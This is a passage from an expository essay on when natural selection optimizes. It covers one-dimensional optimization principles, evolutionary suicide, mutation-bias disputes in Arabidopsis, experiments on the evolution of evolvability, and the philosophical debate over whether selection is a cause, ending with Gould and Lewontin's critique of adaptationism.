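sign of ρ(X, E) = sign of [ψ(X) + φ(E)]

In their terms, the environment affects fitness in an "effectively monotone one-dimensional manner". It is one-dimensional because a single number, φ(E), contains everything about the environment that determines whether a strategy grows or declines. It is monotone because raising that number never turns growth into decline. "Effectively" means that only the sign of the growth rate has to meet these conditions, and its size can depend on the environment in more complicated ways. The result applies to environments that residents can produce, and assumes that inheritance does not permanently prevent a population from reaching a phenotype that is otherwise possible.

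The condition is sufficient because residents have a growth rate of zero, so φ(E) must equal −ψ(resident). A mutant can then spread only if its ψ is higher than the residents', and each replacement raises ψ. The condition is also necessary. If some ψ correctly predicts the winner between any two strategies, we can define φ for the environment that each resident creates as −ψ(resident), and the equation holds.

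Each replacement therefore lowers φ, which measures how good the environment is for the organisms in it. Metz and colleagues call this a pessimization principle, because the eventual winner is the type that can survive in the worst environment.

Competition for one limiting resource meets the condition. Suppose two kinds of algae live in a tank from which water flows out at a constant rate, so each must grow at 0.5 per day to replace its losses. At nutrient concentration R, type A grows at 2R/(R + 9) and type B at R/(R + 2). When nutrients are plentiful, A grows almost twice as fast as B, but it needs a concentration of 3 to replace its losses, compared with 2 for B. A alone consumes nutrients until the concentration falls to 3, where B can grow at 0.6. B then lowers the concentration to 2, where A grows at only 0.36 and dies out. Here φ is the nutrient concentration and ψ is minus the concentration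 a type needs to replace its losses. Metz and colleagues cite early experiments that agreed with this theory, but note that the argument usually fails if the concentration keeps fluctuating.

The forest also meets the condition, although its environment has two variables, the average height H and the share c of seeds that grow into adult trees. A tree more than replaces itself if it produces more than 1/c seeds. This gives ψ = 10h − h²/4 and φ = 200 − 10H − 1/c, which combines the two variables into one number. Selection maximizes ψ while the number of seeds per tree falls from 199 to 100, so an optimization principle does not imply that a population benefits.

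A model in Dieckmann and Ferrière's chapter does not meet the condition. Animals breed once, at age one or age two. Crowding among newborns affects both strategies equally, but crowding among animals that wait reduces only their own chance of reaching age two. Suppose that early breeders have 4 offspring and late breeders 10, and that half of the animals that wait survive when few are waiting. In a population of early breeders, an animal that waits can expect 5 offspring, so waiting spreads. If all the animals wait, crowding might lower their survival to 35 per cent and their expected offspring to 3.5, so early breeding spreads. Any ψ would have to rank each strategy above the other. The population ends up with a mixture of the two strategies, as in the hawk-dove game, which fails the condition for the same reason.

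Gyllenberg and colleagues give a test that needs no description of the environment. No optimization principle exists if two strategies can each invade the other, if two can each keep the other out, or if some strategies form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. If none of these cases occurs, even when ties count, a principle exists under mild mathematical assumptions.

### Growth rate or lifetime reproduction

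Biologists who study when organisms mature and how many offspring they have often assume that selection maximizes either r, the rate at which a type's numbers grow, or R₀, the average number of offspring an individual has in its lifetime. In sexual species, each offspring counts as half because it has two parents. Those who choose R₀ often add that it must equal 1, since populations cannot grow forever. Metz and colleagues resolve the apparent contradiction by specifying the environment for each claim. The winner has the highest R₀ in some fixed reference environment, but its R₀ is 1 in the crowded environment it creates.

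Selection maximizes the growth rate r if crowding raises every individual's death rate by the same amount, whatever their age or type, because this lowers every type's r equally and leaves the types' ranking unchanged. Selection maximizes lifetime reproduction, R₀, if crowding multiplies every type's R₀ by the same factor. This happens, for example, if crowding kills only the very young and the evolving trait affects only later life.

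The choice can greatly change a prediction. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, an earlier version of the same work, compared several kinds of crowding for one imaginary species. An animal that matures at age T produces T − 1 offspring per year from then on, so waiting makes it more fertile but increases the risk of dying first. If juveniles and adults both die at a rate of 0.25 per year without crowding, their formulas give these results:

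| Effect of crowding | What selection maximizes | Age at maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Same extra death rate for all | r | 3.1 years |
| Extra deaths among adults only, or fewer births | R₀ | 5.0 years |
| Extra deaths among juveniles only | ln[(T − 1)/0.25]/T | 2.4 years |

The animals have the same options in each row, so a prediction that they will maximize "reproductive success" is incomplete unless it specifies how crowding affects them.

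### How often the condition holds

Metz and colleagues think that optimization principles are common in published models mainly because theorists, deliberately or not, build models that have them. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe the cases that meet the condition as mathematically "infinitely rare" and do not expect natural environments to be exactly one-dimensional. Rohr and Loeuille (2022), in *Effects of evolution on niche displacement and emergent population properties*, use simple models of competition and also think that most real traits do not lead to optimization. In their models, if a trait affects only a type's own growth rate, selection maximizes growth rate, abundance and the speed of recovery after a disturbance. If the trait also affects how strongly a type suffers from crowding, selection maximizes only abundance. If competition depends on the traits of both competitors, selection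 generally maximizes none of the three.

These judgements are about models and don't come from surveys of species. Exact one-dimensionality may be infinitely rare among possible models, but an optimization principle could still be a good approximation if one factor, such as a scarce nutrient, matters much more than the rest. The mathematics shows that biologists need to justify the assumption for each trait, but not how often they would succeed.

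Defenders of optimization also reply that organisms still maximize fitness given what others do. Maynard Smith and Parker derived the ESS from the assumption that behaviour evolves to maximize individual fitness. Gyllenberg and colleagues agree that an ESS maximizes invasion fitness in the environment it creates, and think this is why optimization models often work well. A biologist can measure the conditions in which animals live, calculate the best strategy for those conditions and compare it with what the animals do.

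This supports a version of MAX-C in which the behaviour of others is part of the environment. The claim is weak for the hawk-dove mixture, where every strategy does equally well, and it does not apply to populations that cycle or have reached a branching point. It also takes the environment as given, even though evolution helped to produce it. Gyllenberg and colleagues point out that such a model is of little use for predicting how fish will evolve under a new fishing regime, because the evolving fish change the conditions that determine which strategy is best.

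## Selection without foresight

Fish that evolve under a new fishing regime do not prepare for the conditions they are creating. Biologists often express this by calling natural selection blind, a word that covers three separate claims:

- Mutations do not arise because they would be useful.
- Selection acts only on present differences in survival and reproduction, whatever their later consequences.
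- Nothing in the process represents a state that the population is supposed to reach.

One of the claims can be true when others are false. A chicken breeder has a goal, such as more eggs, and can reject a good layer whose chicks are likely to be sickly, but still has to wait for mutations that arise without regard to eggs. The wood in the moth example has no breeder and no such goal. The claims about mutations and about present differences need more evidence.

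### How bacteria become resistant

When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, a few cells usually survive and leave resistant descendants. In the early twentieth century, some biologists thought contact with the virus made these cells resistant, while others thought the cells had mutated before the virus arrived. Testing the survivors cannot show which view is right, because their offspring are resistant either way. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, settled the question for one bacterium and one virus by comparing the numbers of survivors in many separate cultures.

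If contact with the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of acquiring it, so similar cultures should have similar numbers of survivors, with a variance equal to the mean. If mutations happen before contact, the number of survivors depends on when they happen. A mutation ten doublings before the virus arrives leaves 1,024 resistant cells, but one two doublings before leaves only four. Most cultures should therefore have few survivors, and an occasional culture hundreds.

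In one experiment, Luria and Delbrück grew 87 cultures of *E. coli*, each from at most a few hundred cells, and spread them on plates covered with virus. The cultures had a mean of 28.6 resistant cells and a variance of 6,431. Four had more than 200, while 29 had none. Under the contact hypothesis, with the same mean, a culture would have less than one chance in a trillion of having none. Ten samples from a single culture had a mean of 16.7 and a variance of 15, so the counting method did not cause the differences between cultures.

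Lederberg and Lederberg (1952), in *Replica Plating and Indirect Selection of Bacterial Mutants*, devised a more direct test. They grew a film of bacteria on a plate without virus, pressed velvet onto it, and used the velvet to copy the film onto several plates with virus. Resistant colonies tended to appear at the same places on each copy, so resistant families must already have been growing at those places on the original. They then took bacteria from a matching place on the original plate, grew them and repeated the procedure. After about four rounds they had a pure resistant strain whose ancestors had never been exposed to the virus. They did the same for resistance to the antibiotic streptomycin.

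These experiments show that useful mutations can arise before they are useful, but they don't rule out that exposure sometimes causes a useful heritable change. *Luria-Delbruck, revisited* (2017) argues that the 1943 results do not exclude a mixture of the two processes. Such mixtures exist, since many bacteria have a CRISPR system, which stores pieces of a virus's DNA in their own genome and uses them to recognize that virus later. *Historical Highlight* (Greenspan and Kukan, 2024) points out that the strain Luria and Delbruck used happened to lack a working CRISPR system, and that their results might otherwise have been harder to interpret. CRISPR is an exception to the claim about mutations, though it only records viruses already encountered.

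Both of the old tests remain useful in disputed cases. *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* applies them to bacteria in which starvation seemed to cause helpful gene duplications, and finds that the duplications began before the starvation.

### The dispute over mutation in *Arabidopsis*

Mutations can be random in this sense without all being equally likely. Some DNA letters change more often than others, for chemical reasons. It would be more surprising if mutations were rarest where they do the most harm.

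Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, reported this pattern in a small flowering plant. Their main data came from lines grown from one randomly chosen seed per generation, which leaves selection very little to act on. Combining several datasets, they found mutations 58 per cent less often within genes than in nearby DNA, and fewer in essential genes than in genes with more specialized functions. They proposed that DNA repair concentrates on genes whose packaging proteins carry a certain chemical mark. Selection is probably too weak to adjust the mutation rate of a single gene, for the reasons Lynch gave, but it might favour a mechanism that protects thousands of genes at once.

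Wang, Ho and colleagues replied in *Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate variation* (2023) that most of these mutations were probably errors. Only 3.7 per cent of 4,322 passed conventional checks. Sequencing machines can misread letters near a run of As or Ts, and when Wang and colleagues simulated these errors, they got the same dip within genes. In the more reliable data, essential genes did not mutate less than others. Charlesworth and Jensen had already shown in *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana* (2022) that a supporting pattern in wild plants could result from selection against harmful mutations, without any difference in mutation rates.

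In an *Author Correction* (2023), Monroe, Srikant and colleagues acknowledged that their code had processed some DNA reads twice in one dataset, which made single errors look like repeated observations. But in their *Reply to* Wang's group, Monroe, Murray and colleagues (2023) also analysed more than 10,000 mutations inherited through seeds, from several independent studies, and again found fewer mutations within genes and in essential genes. The reduction within genes disappeared in plants that lacked a particular repair protein, which sequencing errors would not explain.

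The reply makes it likely that repair protects genes in *Arabidopsis*, but newer work casts doubt on the proposed mechanism and on how general the pattern is. In *Mutational consequences of perturbing DNA repair and chromatin state in Arabidopsis*, Meyer and Schmitz (2026) disabled several repair systems and found that, excluding mobile DNA elements, only one protects genes more than the DNA between them. That system responds when damage stalls the copying of a gene into RNA (*Exploring the Relationship Between Gene Expression and Low-Frequency Somatic Mutations in Arabidopsis*). Five of the six mutants with altered packaging proteins had normal mutation rates. *Strong correlations between mutation rates and selective constraint in the human genome?* (Barroso and Ragsdale, 2026) reports higher mutation rates in human protein-coding genes than in DNA that selection does not affect.

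Even if Monroe and colleagues are right about *Arabidopsis*, a plant in a drought does not get more of the mutations that would help it survive. Better repair of a gene prevents helpful and harmful mutations alike. It benefits the plant because most mutations in important genes are harmful, as they were in its ancestors.

### Selection that ends in extinction

Darwin wrote in 1859 that natural selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself". The selfish population and the forest of tall trees are already hard to reconcile with this claim, but both survive. In evolutionary suicide, selection drives a viable population to extinction.

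Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, model consumers that eat a living resource. The resource needs company to reproduce. Without consumers, it settles at a density of 1 if it starts above 0.125, and dies out if it starts below. Let N be the density of the resource, C the density of all consumers, and s how intensively a type of consumer harvests. With the values that Parvinen and Dieckmann chose, a type grows at this rate:

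growth rate = 0.9sN − 0.1 − 6C

The first term is the food a consumer turns into offspring, 0.1 is its basic death rate, and 6C is the extra death rate from competition with other consumers. All consumers face the same N and C, so a type that harvests more always grows faster. If the residents harvest at 3, the resource settles at 0.67 and the residents' growth rate is zero. A mutant that harvests at 3.1 then grows at about 0.06 per unit of time and replaces them. A consumer that harvested less would leave most of the uneaten food to its rivals.

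Setting both growth rates to zero gives the densities at each stage:

| Harvesting intensity | Stable density of resource | Unstable density of resource | Density of consumers at the stable point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 4.3 | none | none | none |

The unstable density is a tipping point. Near it, a small disturbance can send the resource back to its stable density or on to extinction. As harvesting increases, the stable density falls and the tipping point rises, until they meet at a harvesting intensity of about 4.283. Beyond that, the resource cannot persist with its consumers, and both die out. A mutant that harvests at 4.3 still outgrows residents that harvest at 4.2, because it gains its advantage immediately, before the collapse.

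In this version, fitness depends on both N and C, and no optimization principle exists. To test whether selection is safer when one does exist, Parvinen and Dieckmann remove the competition term, 6C. A consumer's fitness then depends only on the density of the resource, so the one-dimensional condition holds. Selection maximizes s, so the winner is the type that can live on the least food, as with the algae in the tank. Unlike the nutrients in that tank, which flowed in at a constant rate, this resource has to reproduce.

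Without competition to limit them, the consumers become numerous at much lower harvesting intensities. Above about 0.222, the two populations cycle. Consumers multiply and eat most of the resource, then starve, and the resource recovers. More intensive harvesting widens these swings. Just below 0.224, a swing takes the resource so low that it cannot recover, and both populations die out, even though every replacement up to that point raised the quantity that selection maximizes.

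Selection can drive a population extinct even without frequency dependence. In a second model, a type that grows faster has the same proportional advantage in every environment. Selection keeps raising the growth rate, which makes the population fluctuate chaotically until it dies out. We can therefore use an optimization principle to predict which type will win, but not whether it will go extinct as a result.

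Parvinen and Dieckmann mention several things that could prevent such a collapse, including a cost of harvesting, movement between local populations, and kinship within them. They add that the fossil record contains many extinctions but seldom shows whether evolutionary suicide caused them. Most of the evidence that evolutionary suicide can happen outside a model comes from laboratories.

One such experiment used the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, where a minority become hardy spores and many of the rest die. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* describes "cheaters" that make few spores alone but more than their share when mixed with cooperative cells. In 2003 Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed several cheater strains with a cooperative strain and put the mixtures through repeated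 cycles of starvation and regrowth. Some cheaters persisted alongside the cooperators. Others became so common that the number of spores crashed. Then either the cheaters disappeared and the cooperators recovered, or the whole population died out. A strain can therefore spread by exploiting others without always destroying the population.

### A detour in the neck

Selection on present differences also leaves traces in anatomy. The recurrent laryngeal nerve connects the brain to the larynx, or voice box. On the left side it runs down into the chest, loops under the aorta and climbs back up the neck. In a giraffe this detour is several metres long. In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a short path to the gills, passing behind one of the arteries that leave the heart. As the ancestors of mammals evolved necks and their hearts moved further back, the artery pulled the nerve along.

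Each small lengthening of the nerve did little harm. Rerouting it would have required changing how the embryo lays out its nerves and arteries, and apparently no small change of that kind was an improvement. A direct route can work, since in fewer than 1 per cent of people an unusual arrangement of arteries allows the nerve on the right side to go almost straight to the larynx, usually without harming the voice. The usual nerve also serves the windpipe and gullet on its way up, so the detour has some use, but that hardly explains why it is several metres long in a giraffe. The nerve is a good example of a local peak. It works well, but its route makes sense only as the result of small changes to the anatomy of a fish.

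### Bacteria that evolved a genetic switch

Selection may be able to improve evolvability, an organism's capacity to evolve in future, even if it acts only on present differences. Lineages can differ in how readily they produce useful mutations, and those that do so more readily may outlast the rest. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) tested whether selection among lineages could favour useful patterns of mutation.

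The experiment used two forms of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. One makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of a liquid, where there is oxygen. The other makes no cellulose and does well once a mat exists. The researchers started each lineage from one form and gave it three or six days to produce the other by mutation. They then used a single colony of the new form to start the next round, in which the lineage had to change back. They replaced any lineage that failed with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.

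One of the four groups of eight lineages died out. In each of the other three, the descendants of a single lineage took over. Two of these three lineages had lost a DNA repair gene, which raised mutation rates throughout their genomes at least 300-fold. In the third, the mutation rate rose about 10,000-fold at one site and stayed the same elsewhere.

The site is a sequence of seven DNA letters in a gene that controls cellulose production. Cells sometimes add or drop a copy of the sequence when they replicate their DNA. Because cells read genes in groups of three letters, one extra copy shifts how the rest of the gene is read and switches the gene off. Dropping the copy switches it back on. More copies make further additions or losses more likely. After lineages began to use this switch, the share that failed at each change fell from 26 to 10 per cent.

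No step required foresight. Before the switch appeared, the gene had acquired 24 mutations, each of which helped cells take the form they needed at the time. Several also made cells transcribe the gene into RNA more often, with the side effect of making the sequence more likely to slip. Lineages with equally well-adapted cells could therefore differ in how easily they would make the next change. Because the researchers replaced lineages that failed, selection favored those that could make it more easily.

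Barnett and colleagues observed this selection in a follow-up experiment. They started 32 lineages from bacteria with one extra copy of the sequence and allowed only a day for each change. Lineages that made the first change by dropping the copy all failed at the second, because they had lost the means to make it. Those that made the first change by adding copies survived and ended with an average of eight extra copies.

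The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release, *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics*, presents these results as a challenge to the view that evolution lacks foresight. The paper itself is worded more carefully and calls natural selection a blind process. The switch works because the same two conditions kept returning. It produces cells of both forms whether or not the environment is about to change, and would keep producing the wrong form if the environment stopped changing. The switch also does not make resistance to a new antibiotic more likely to arise by mutation than it was before the experiment.

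The switch can still indirectly help bacteria adapt to something new. Lineages that used it to change from the mat-forming type were more than three times as likely to pick up a second mutation in the same round, and some of these mutations improved growth. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cells that switch early have more time to adapt in other ways.

They also acknowledge that their regime was contrived, because selection among lineages is usually much weaker than selection among individuals. Disease-causing bacteria may be an exception. They repeatedly face immune defences, often after only a few cells have passed to a new host, and many have similar repeated sequences in genes that affect their surfaces.

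## Whether selection is a cause or a statistical summary

Biologists routinely describe selection as a cause, writing that it drives a population extinct or keeps the sickle allele at one copy in nine. Some philosophers take this literally and count selection among the causes of evolution. Others think that only individual births, deaths and matings have effects, and that "selection" is a name for their total. On this view, selection is like a class average, which summarizes the pupils' marks but doesn't cause any of them. If that is right, selection cannot optimize organisms, even in populations whose mean fitness climbs to a peak.

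### Selection as a force

The philosopher Elliott Sober gave the causal view its best-known form in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), which models evolutionary theory on Newton's mechanics. Matthen and Ariew (2002), in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, divide the analogy into four parts:

- **A zero-force law.** A body keeps its speed and direction unless a force acts on it. Likewise, allele frequencies stay the same unless an evolutionary force acts on the population.
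- **Source laws.** These state where each force comes from. Mass produces gravity, and birds that notice pale moths on dark bark produce selection. Mutation, migration and drift are also forces.
- **A rule for adding forces.** Forces that act together combine into a total.
- **A consequence law.** This gives the change that the total force produces. Newton's version is that force equals mass times acceleration, and Sober's is the equations of population genetics.

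Suppose birds make the dark allele D more common in the moth wood while mutation turns some copies of D into d. On Sober's account, selection and mutation are opposing forces, and the frequency of D settles where they balance.

### Coin tosses and investment accounts

Matthen and Ariew think the analogy fails, and drift is their first example. Allele frequencies change by chance even if all types are equally fit, so Sober has to call drift a force to save the zero-force law. Matthen and Ariew compare drift to tossing a fair coin four times. Six of the 16 possible sequences contain two heads, and only one contains four. Four heads is less likely, but tossing a fair coin four times explains both results. No extra force called "chance" acts only when the result is unusual. Similarly, if a fitter type takes over one population and a less fit type takes over another under identical conditions,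 the same probabilities explain both outcomes.

Matthen and Ariew argue that, in general, there is no fact about how much of a particular history was due to chance. Suppose one animal has better eyesight than another. If the weak-sighted animal falls off a cliff, that looks like selection, and if lightning kills the sharp-sighted one, that looks like drift. But both deaths have ordinary causes and change allele frequencies, and Matthen and Ariew point out that the probabilities already allow for lightning, which is as likely to strike one animal as the other. In a later article, they reject as incoherent the idea that selection contributed 80 per cent to the evolution of the human eye and drift 20 per cent.

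They also deny that selection can act alone, as gravity can, because its effects depend on how organisms inherit their traits. For example, almost all homozygotes for some gene might die at conception while most heterozygotes survive. If the organisms were asexual, heterozygotes would soon be the only type. If offspring were a blend of their parents, as Darwin believed, the population would settle on an intermediate type. Under Mendelian inheritance, heterozygous parents would keep producing homozygotes that die. The philosophers Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew, who defended the statistical view in a separate 2002 paper, distinguish this equilibrium from that of an oil drop held still between gravity and an electric force. An experimenter can isolate gravity's effect on the drop by switching off the electric field, but nobody can isolate selection's effect by switching off inheritance.

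Forces also have a common unit, but the advantages that biologists study one at a time often do not. Matthen and Ariew imagine a species that cares for its young, resists malaria, and is weak but quick. No general rule combines these traits into a single fitness value, so geneticists usually estimate overall fitness by counting offspring. That estimate measures how fast a type is spreading but doesn't explain why it spreads.

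Matthen and Ariew compare selection to an investment account with $100 in a fund that grows at 6 per cent a year and $100 in one that grows at 2 per cent. The whole account grows at 4 per cent at first and at about 5.3 per cent after 40 years, because most of the money is by then in the better fund. The average growth rate rises predictably even though neither fund's rate has changed. This rise is real, but it follows from the two funds' growth rates and is not itself a cause of the money's growth. Matthen and Ariew think the same is true of selection, which they call a "mathematical aggregate" of individual events.

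These arguments seriously weaken the comparison with Newton's forces, but they are less effective against the claim that selection is a cause, because something can be a cause even if nobody can work out its share of the effect. Matthen and Ariew mention an eighteen-year-old man who has a collision at night, in the rain, after three pints of beer. They are right that the beer, the rain and his age do not act separately. But he might have got home safely without the beer, and for most purposes that is enough to make the beer a cause.

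### The number of founding flies

Reisman and Forber (2004), in *Manipulation and the Causes of Evolution*, rely on the principle that A is a cause of B if systematically changing A changes B. To show that drift passes this test, they use Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky's (1957) fruit fly experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of Interaction between Genetic Drift and Natural Selection*.

The flies carried two versions of one chromosome, which behaved like two alleles of a gene and each started at a frequency of 50 per cent. Some populations had 20 founders and others had 4,000, but all of them then grew to between roughly 1,000 and 4,000 adults. Selection moved the versions towards an equilibrium, but their final frequencies varied more among the populations with 20 founders than among those with 4,000. The flies came from crosses between stocks from different regions, so they varied in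 many other genes, and those genes affected how well each version of the chromosome did. Twenty founders carry a small and uneven sample of that variation. Chance at the founding therefore altered how selection worked later, after the populations had grown.

Reisman and Forber hold that the experimenters manipulated drift by changing the number of founders, which is a property of a population rather than of any individual fly. The philosopher Roberta Millstein also places selection at the level of the population, but for a different reason. Millstein defines selection as a process in which physical differences between organisms affect which of them reproduce, and differences can exist only within a group. Drift is a process in which such differences are irrelevant to which organisms reproduce. On this account, the cliff and the lightning are different kinds of event, whether or not anyone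 can work out how much each kind contributed to a long history.

A statisticalist can accept the result of the fly experiment but describe it differently, by analogy with coin tossing. The share of heads typically differs from 50 per cent by about 25 percentage points in four tosses and by about 2.5 points in 400. Someone who tosses the coin more often narrows the spread of results by changing the number of tosses, not by acting on a separate thing called chance.

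Bourrat (2018), in *Natural Selection and Drift as Individual-Level Causes of Evolution*, agrees with Reisman and Forber that drift is a cause, but argues that in this experiment it acts at the level of individuals, here single copies of an allele. Suppose flies have one copy of each gene, half carry allele A and half carry B, and a second gene, their genetic background, has ten equally common versions that affect reproduction. With 20 founders, a fly with A has a 65 per cent chance that at least one fly with B shares its version of the second gene. With 4,000 founders, a match is almost certain, so the comparison between A and B is fairer. If all the founders had the same version, their number would no longer matter in this way. Bourrat concludes that genetic background is a better explanation than the number of founders, because its connection with the outcome holds under a wider range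 of conditions.

A follow-up by Dobzhansky and Spassky in 1962 supports the point about background. They started ten populations with 20 flies each. The five descended from a single pair diverged much less than the five whose ancestors came from different regions. It is less clear that this makes individuals the cause, because the two sets of populations differed in how much the flies varied, and variation is not a property of a single fly or allele. Bourrat also accepts that selection and drift can be population-level causes if births and deaths are truly indeterministic, and in some cases of frequency dependence.

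### By-products and causal models

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued in 2007 that selection could have effects of its own even if individual lives and deaths account for every change in a population. They think the opposing view, that selection is an epiphenomenon (a by-product with no effects of its own), depends on an unfair test. We can test whether a car's shadow helps to propel the car by changing the shadow and leaving the car alone. We cannot change selection and leave the lives that make it up as they were, just as we cannot heat a gas without altering how its molecules move. This does not show that temperature has no effects, and Shapiro and Sober think the same is true of selection.

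*Autonomous Statistical Explanations and Epiphenomenalism* replies that the statistical view never needed selection to be a by-product. It compares modern evolutionary theory with Francis Galton's explanation of why very tall parents tend to have children closer to average height. Galton could derive this from the way heights vary and how closely children resemble their parents, without knowing what made anyone tall. On this version, a statisticalist can accept that selection has causes, and even that it is a cause, and need only deny that the explanation has to mention causes. That is a much weaker claim than the one that started the dispute. Matthen and Ariew had themselves allowed in 2002 that fitness values might count as causes in a probabilistic sense, but they denied that selection is a process in which each state of the population produces the next. They compared it to heat spreading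 through a pan of water, which is the sum of countless collisions between molecules.

In *Four Pillars of Statisticalism*, Walsh, Ariew and Matthen (2017) maintain the stronger position that selection and drift are not "discrete, apportionable causes". One of their reasons, as Bourrat explains, is that what counts as selection or drift depends on the biologist's model, whereas causes are supposed to exist however we describe them. Causalists reply that causal claims in general depend on context.

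*Causal Foundations of Evolutionary Genetics* (Otsuka 2014) gives the most detailed causalist answer. Its models start from simple assumptions about how traits affect reproduction and how offspring inherit them, and generate the statistics that geneticists use to predict evolution. The moth example shows why such assumptions matter. Dark moths might survive better because birds overlook them on sooty bark, or because they happen to live on a side of the wood with fewer birds. The covariance between colour and survival could be the same in both cases, but cleaning the bark would remove the advantage only in the first. Sober calls the first case "selection for" dark colour, because the colour itself helps moths survive, and the second only "selection of" dark moths. A biologist cannot tell from the covariance which is happening, so a purely statistical theory leaves out something that biologists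 want to know.

Yet the cause in this example is the effect of a moth's colour on its survival, and statisticalists locate causes in individual lives. McLoone (2018), in *Why a Convincing Argument for Causalism Cannot Entirely Eschew Population-Level Properties*, explains that Otsuka identifies selection with the causal relationship between a trait and fitness, so that changing the strength of this relationship can make a population evolve. McLoone objects that the argument still needs facts about the population. For instance, if every moth in the wood is dark, strengthening the effect of colour on survival will not change any allele frequency.

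The dispute is unresolved. Bourrat thought in 2018 that the statisticalists had yet to rebut Otsuka's arguments. *A critical review of the statisticalist debate* (Otsuka 2015) divides the question into three, and Pence's *The Causal Structure of Natural Selection* traces the dispute to the introduction of statistics into a theory that Darwin had stated without them. Pence points out that the two camps have been answering several independent questions at once, including how to define fitness and drift, and how causes work in systems with more than one level. Someone can therefore reject Sober's view of selection as a force, as Matthen and Ariew do, and still agree with Reisman and Forber that interventions on populations have effects, a combination that seems to fit the evidence best.

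### Who or what does the optimizing

Treating selection as a cause doesn't settle which way it pushes a population. A causalist can say that it pushes mean fitness up in the moth wood, but has to say that it pushes mean fitness down in the selfish population from the discussion of Fisher's theorem.

Some causalists go further and ask what selection would achieve if nothing interfered with it. Matthen and Ariew consider it a mistake to judge the "power" of selection against such an optimum. In the sickle-cell population, mean fitness stops at 0.911 under Mendelian inheritance. If people reproduced asexually, those with one copy of the sickle allele would take over and mean fitness would reach 1.0. But asexual reproduction is also a form of inheritance, so the difference does not measure how strongly inheritance resists selection. The figure of 1.0 shows what would happen in another kind of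 population, not what selection does by itself. Matthen and Ariew accept the comparison itself, and recommend explaining the survival of the sickle allele by asking what would have happened without malaria or without sexual reproduction.

Statisticalists can accept every proof that mean fitness rises under given conditions, just as they accept that the investment account's growth rate climbs towards 6 per cent even though no one moved any money to the better fund. In the moth wood, birds eat pale moths and dark moths live to lay eggs. A statisticalist will say that these events alone made the population dark, and has to give up the idea that selection was a further cause. The moths and their wood can still be an optimizing system by Alex Flint's definition, which does not require one part of a system to optimize the rest.

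## The dispute over adaptationism

A biologist who finds an unfamiliar organ usually begins by asking what it is for, on the assumption that selection favoured the organ because it did something useful. Adaptationism is confidence in such reasoning. In its strongest form it comes close to MAX-C, the claim that organisms at equilibrium have the phenotype that maximizes their own fitness. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked adaptationism in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979). The title refers to Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks that noses exist to hold up spectacles.

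### The spandrels of San Marco

The central dome of St Mark's Basilica in Venice rests on four round arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. Each spandrel holds a mosaic in which an evangelist sits at the top and, below him, a man representing a biblical river pours water into the narrow end. Gould and Lewontin say that the spandrels are an unavoidable result of putting a dome on arches, and that the artists then used them. The pictures fit so well, however, that a visitor might think the architect built the arches to make triangles for the mosaics.

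"The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm" (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) accuses biologists of mistaking byproducts for adaptations, like a visitor to San Marco who thinks the spandrels were built to hold the mosaics, when they result from setting a dome on arches. According to the paper, biologists divide an organism into traits, assume selection could have shaped each one separately, and invent a use for each. If a trait looks imperfect, they call it a compromise between two uses, so even imperfection counts as a product of optimization.

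If the first use proposed for a trait turns out to be wrong, the biologist looks for a second. Palaeontologists once thought that the zigzag edges of some clam-like shells made them stronger, and later that they kept large particles out while the animal fed. Gould and Lewontin accept that the later explanation may be right, but object that the palaeontologists who proposed it never considered whether the zigzag might have no use.

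Gould and Lewontin also think that biologists accept adaptive stories too easily. David Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The resident males attacked the model and their own mates most the first time. Barash reasoned that a rival is a threat only while he can still father the eggs. Gould and Lewontin replied that the males might have learned that the model was harmless, and that Barash could have tested this by showing it to other males for the first time after laying.

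Their alternatives include genetic drift and limits on what an embryo can develop into. A trait may also be a by-product of selection on something else. One source of by-products is allometry, in which one part of the body grows at a different rate from the whole. Suppose that among related species of deer, antler length rises with shoulder height to the power 1.8. A species twice as tall then has antlers about 3.5 times as long. If selection favours taller deer because they can reach more food, their antlers will lengthen out of proportion to their bodies, even if the extra length is useless. A biologist could wrongly conclude that the antlers are so long because stags fight with them. Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, can also produce by-products, and could explain the shrinking beaks in the example of Lande's equation.

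Gould later recalled in *The Pattern of Life's History* that he wrote nearly all of the paper. He said it criticized the idea that selection explains everything about the form of organisms, not natural selection itself.

### Replies from biologists and philosophers

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr answered in 1983 that the alternatives all involve selection somewhere and so belong to the adaptationist programme. But selection lengthened the antlers only by acting on height. In Sober's terms, there was selection of long antlers but no selection for them, so their length need not be optimal even though selection was involved.

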